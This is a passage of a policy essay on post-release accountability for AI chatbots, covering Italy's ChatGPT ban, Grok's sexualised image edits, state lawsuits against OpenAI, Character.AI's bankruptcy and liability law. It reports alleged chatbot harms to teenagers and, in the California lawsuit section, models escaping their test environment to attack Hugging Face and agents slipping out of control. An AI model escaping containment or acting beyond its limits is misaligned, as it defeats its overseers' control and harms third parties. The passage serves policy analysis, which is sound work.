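The threat to leave a supplier works only while leaving is practical. Companies offered their models to agencies for a dollar or less, and Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told Reuters that the companies wanted federal staff to reach the point where they "can’t imagine doing their jobs without generative AI". An agency whose staff depend on a model that much will find it hard to suspend it over a fault, whatever the contract allows. Agencies therefore have good reason to use the cheap first year to settle the terms for testing and for switching suppliers.

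A buyer's influence also depends on its size. GSA can ask a developer to change a model, but a clinic with six doctors can only decline to buy it. Declining doesn't change the public app, which the doctors can still use on their own phones.

Small buyers could do better by sharing results. Suppose ten hospitals each run the 3,000-use pilot described earlier, and the model has a fault that affects one use in 10,000. Each hospital has about a 26% chance of seeing the fault, so two or three of the ten would typically find it. Unless they tell the others, the rest may well buy the model without knowing about the fault. If all ten share their results, there is a 95% chance that they all find out.

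## Recalls, regulators and courts after release

A hospital that finds a fault in a chatbot can cancel its contract, but everyone else can keep using the product. Once a model is public, the developer can change or withdraw it, a regulator can order the developer to stop offering it, and people harmed by the model can sue. An insurer can also refuse to cover the developer, and the developer can go out of business.

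The developer is usually the fastest to act after a release. OpenAI began to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o four days after launching it, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 when the government restricted it. A company that disputes the fault, or makes money from it, has less reason to act quickly.

| Product | Launch | First known harm | First official action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
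| ChatGPT in Italy | 30 November 2022 | March 2023: data breach | 30 March 2023: order by the privacy regulator | Service returned on 28 April 2023 |
| Grok's image editing on X | Late December 2025 | Within days | 2 January 2026: order from India | X restricted the feature by mid-January |
| ChatGPT and suicide | 30 November 2022 | April 2025: death of a 16-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT | September 2025: US federal inquiry | Teen version in August 2026; at least ten state lawsuits |
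| Character.AI | September 2022 | February 2024: death of a 14-year-old whose mother blames the chatbot | December 2024: investigation by Texas | Limits on minors in November 2025, bankruptcy in October 2026 |

Officials acted within about ten days in the first two cases, but took about five months over ChatGPT and suicide and more than nine over Character.AI. The last two took longer partly because a picture on X is visible immediately, while a private conversation may be discovered only when a family looks through a phone.

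### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT after a data breach reported on 20 March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DPA order blocking OpenAI ChatGPT due to alleged non-compliance*. A bug had let some users see the titles of other people's chats. According to WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante also suspected OpenAI of using personal data unlawfully and objected that ChatGPT had no system to keep children out. The regulator had used the same power in February against Replika, a "virtual friend" chatbot (Data Protection Report, 2023).

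The order of 30 March required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can't work without processing what people type, so this amounted to a ban. OpenAI blocked Italian users, though Sam Altman said the company believed it was following privacy law.

Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* lists the conditions the regulator set on 12 April for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to that use, and give them a way to correct or delete false statements about themselves. New users had to declare that they were adults. The company had to submit a plan for age verification by the end of May and introduce the checks by the end of September. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, months before the checks were due, so a child could still get in by typing a false age.

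Within a month, the Garante won terms for a whole country that a single school could hardly have negotiated. But its powers came from privacy law. Apart from false statements about people, none of its conditions dealt with whether ChatGPT's answers were safe.

The regulator did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, when it imposed a €15 million penalty that the company called disproportionate. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, three years after the breach.

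### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit photographs with Grok, and people began asking it to undress women and children. On 2 January, India's government ordered X to fix the problem and report back within 72 hours. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general also opened an investigation and demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing such images of minors. Arizona's attorney general opened another (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X's AI Chatbot*).

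On 9 January, X made image editing in replies available only to paying users, and on 14 January it announced stricter rules for pictures of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks of their bans.

Elon Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added that Grok makes images only when users ask, and that if someone tricks it into an unexpected result, the company fixes the fault at once. Branch, a campaigner against federal use of Grok, answers in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* that a developer can't call a system controlled if users can predictably get past its safeguards. Branch cites independent tests in which the problem persisted after the announced fix, particularly on Grok's own website and app. More than thirty organisations had written to the White House about Grok's safety months earlier.

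These responses were fast for governments, but the images spread faster. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children, or roughly 2,100 a day. If the estimate is roughly right, thousands of these images of children existed before India sent its order, and nobody can recall the copies people saved.

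### The states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The state accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The same month, several other states sent OpenAI a subpoena about users' safety, and the company promised to respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026).

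Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states filed separately but with the same outside lawyers. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for $2.035 billion, announced in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026).

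Florida's lawsuit treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, so the state has to show that something is wrong with the chatbot itself. The eight states instead rely mainly on consumer protection law and argue that OpenAI called the product safe when it wasn't. That may be easier to prove, because they can compare the company's public statements with its internal documents. But a company could reduce this kind of liability by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

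OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' examples may predate that release. The states doubt that the new version is safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new version's protections didn't work as intended.

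Altman had told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, answered that she and her colleagues "refuse to accept that". Most people accept some harm from useful products such as cars. It is harder to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care and told parents the truth, and no court has yet done so in these cases.

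OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It made a similar argument about causation after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued that August. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

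The states' suits against OpenAI could take years. State attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its social networks, and Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion in August 2026. If the OpenAI suits also take about three years, and the company keeps releasing a major model about every ten weeks, it will have released about fifteen more by the time they end. A judgment on the old models could still change the new ones, because the states are also asking for court orders about how ChatGPT works.

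California sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The lawsuit concerns a two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face in July by models that had not been released to the public. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, missed earlier signs that they had escaped their test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has said that its review found nothing close to the July incident.

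### Character.AI: settlements, limits and a sale

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long romantic and sexual exchange with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

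Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and did so the following month, 21 months after Sewell's death and more than three years after launch. A school or parents' group could have asked on the first day about sexual role-play with children, but the company didn't need anyone's approval to launch.

In January 2026 Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused a death. Kentucky sued the company the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first action by a state against an AI chatbot.

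Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) mentions high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasises the cost of development. The lawsuits were therefore not the only cause of the bankruptcy.

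Character.AI's bankruptcy shows a weakness of relying on courts. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits, and people with claims then have to share what is left with other creditors. Character.AI owed more than $50 million and the two winning bids came to about $52 million, so there may be little for families whose claims are still undecided.

The product is also likely to outlast the company. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm created in November, won the app, brand and models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The sale still needs the court's approval.

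Users' conversations were among the assets for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected, saying the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI has since said that it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, but adults' data will go to the new owner.

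### What the law requires at release

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law on frontier models. None of them makes a developer wait for approval.

| Law | Main duties before or at release | Power over a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No power to block; fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
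| New York's RAISE Act | Publish similar documents | No power to block; fines | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test it and reduce serious risks | Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a certain size. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains that because companies know most about their models, the state lets them design their own safeguards but makes them disclose evidence that officials can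 check. The report expresses hope that this evidence will lead to better laws later.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide falls far below that threshold, even if it does the same to others in separate conversations. California therefore sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

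The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed that ban and brought the bill closer to SB 53. Under the amended bill, companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident.

The European Commission has the strongest power of the three. If a company refuses to restrict or withdraw a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle it could act around launch day, because developers of the most powerful models must notify it within two weeks of knowing that they will cross the size threshold. But unlike drug companies, AI developers don't need a regulator's approval before they sell, so the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. Developers also have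 until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### Whether liability can replace review

Supporters of liability argue that it protects consumers without making them wait. A court can examine what went wrong, which a reviewer would have had to guess in advance. The company can launch when it thinks the product is ready, but it has a reason to be careful because it will pay damages for its mistakes. If it misses a fault, it can correct a hosted model in hours, so people don't have to give up the benefits of early access.

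Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends part of this argument. Under the law of negligence, a company has to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers this well suited to models that can act as speakers, tools or agents, because it is flexible and takes account of a product's benefits to other people. Roughly, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which:

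B < d × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the possible loss, and d is how much the precaution lowers the chance of that loss. But the company's own saving depends on what it would actually have to pay. If victims recover only a share s of their losses, and the company has assets A, its expected saving is:

d × (the smaller of s × L and A)

Suppose a chatbot's bad tax advice will cost 2,000 people $1,000 each, or $2 million in total, unless the company spends $1 million on a fix. If every victim recovers the money, the company would save $1 million by fixing the chatbot. If only one in ten sues, the company would pay $200,000 in damages and have no financial reason to fix it. State lawsuits can help because one attorney general can seek penalties for harm to thousands of people.

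A company that causes a disaster can lose no more than its assets. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion loss by one in a thousand. The safeguard prevents $100 million in losses on average, but it saves a company with $5 billion in assets only $5 million, so the company would do better financially to take the risk.

Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, because insurers with their own money at stake might demand tests before covering a launch. But insurers are wary of AI because one fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

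Ramakrishnan worries most that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers, because what they find may be used against them. The states' lawsuits cite warnings from OpenAI's staff and the company's admissions about Hugging Face. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to test. Ramakrishnan therefore calls liability alone inadequate and in some ways "perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate and reduce risks in advance.

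In liability cases, courts can force companies to hand over documents, an advantage that critics of liability can overlook. A voluntary test of ChatGPT would not have entitled an outsider to read OpenAI's internal warnings. But the disclosure comes after the harm, and its value depends on whether the harm can be put right.

Money can fully compensate someone who lost $1,000 through bad tax advice, but not Garcia, the Raines, or a girl whose altered photograph is on strangers' phones. Fast correction doesn't help them either, because it protects only the next person, and with open weights it can't do even that. The only options for harms like these are to prevent the first cases or accept them.

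Review before release would not have prevented all of these harms. Sewell Setzer's conversations went on for months, and a tester with a week of access might never have seen such an attachment form. But the tester could have found within an hour that Character.AI's characters would engage in sexual role-play with someone who claimed to be 14. With Grok, a tester could have uploaded a photograph of a consenting adult and asked it to undress them in about a minute.
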